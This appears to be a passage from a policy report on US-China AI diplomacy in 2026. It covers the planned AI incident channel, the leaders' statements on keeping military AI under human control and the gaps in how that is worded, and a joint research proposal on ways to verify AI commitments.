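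Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A channel of this kind may therefore close during the sort of crisis it was built for.

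### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government had not issued a parallel statement when the Asia Society published its paper on the coming talks, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

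The firmest commitments came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Both governments announced in writing that they would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text also refers to "SI", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

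| Occasion | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| September, Washington | "AI must be kept under human control" | China's written account |
| September, Washington | A future memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces | A written statement from China's foreign ministry |
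| November, Shenzhen | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI | A television interview with the US Treasury secretary |

The sentences announcing the channel do not define "incident", and the two sides may understand the word differently. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, notes that English distinguishes "safety" from "security" while Chinese uses one word for both. It adds that Americans worry about AI destroying humanity, whereas Chinese officials and experts are more concerned with specific harms from its everyday use. A government that did not report an event could therefore claim that the event was not an incident.

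Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, and that the two sides had mainly stated their positions and concerns and planned to take up specific issues in November. In early October, Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel had begun to operate, according to CCTV News. On 24 November, a commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system.

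The statement on military AI is the least formal of these commitments, although it bears most directly on weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. News reports of the agreement are based on that interview.

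Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picked and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The other side would struggle to detect a breach from the strike alone. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

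Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, classifies the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They include no verification or enforcement, and would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power. She thinks both governments feel torn because they are competing fiercely over AI but also fear what it might do to decisions about nuclear weapons, so talks that limit neither side suit them.

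Her reading fits the dialogue and the incident channel well. The understanding that Bessent described is harder to classify. Unlike a hotline, it concerns what armed forces may do, which makes it closer to a rule on conduct, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But only one side has described it in detail, and neither has proposed a way to check it.

### A joint proposal for verification

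Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work out what checking could involve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) starts from the idea that governments first have to turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. "No training run above a certain size takes place in this data centre without a declaration" is much closer to a claim that an inspector could test than a broad goal such as "humans stay in control".

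They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and present the three as complementary. METR's work inside Anthropic is presumably an example of oversight, since it depends on people with access to records and staff. Zero-knowledge proofs of training would be proof-based, and taps on a data centre's cables would be infrastructure-based. Combining them makes sense because a proof covers only the work a state declares, while people may hear about work it has hidden.

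Shih and colleagues judge that the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. They discuss shared commitments on AI safety, where each government may want the other to believe that it is complying. A government that prefers to keep its rival uncertain about its exploits or targeting software has much less reason to take part in verification.
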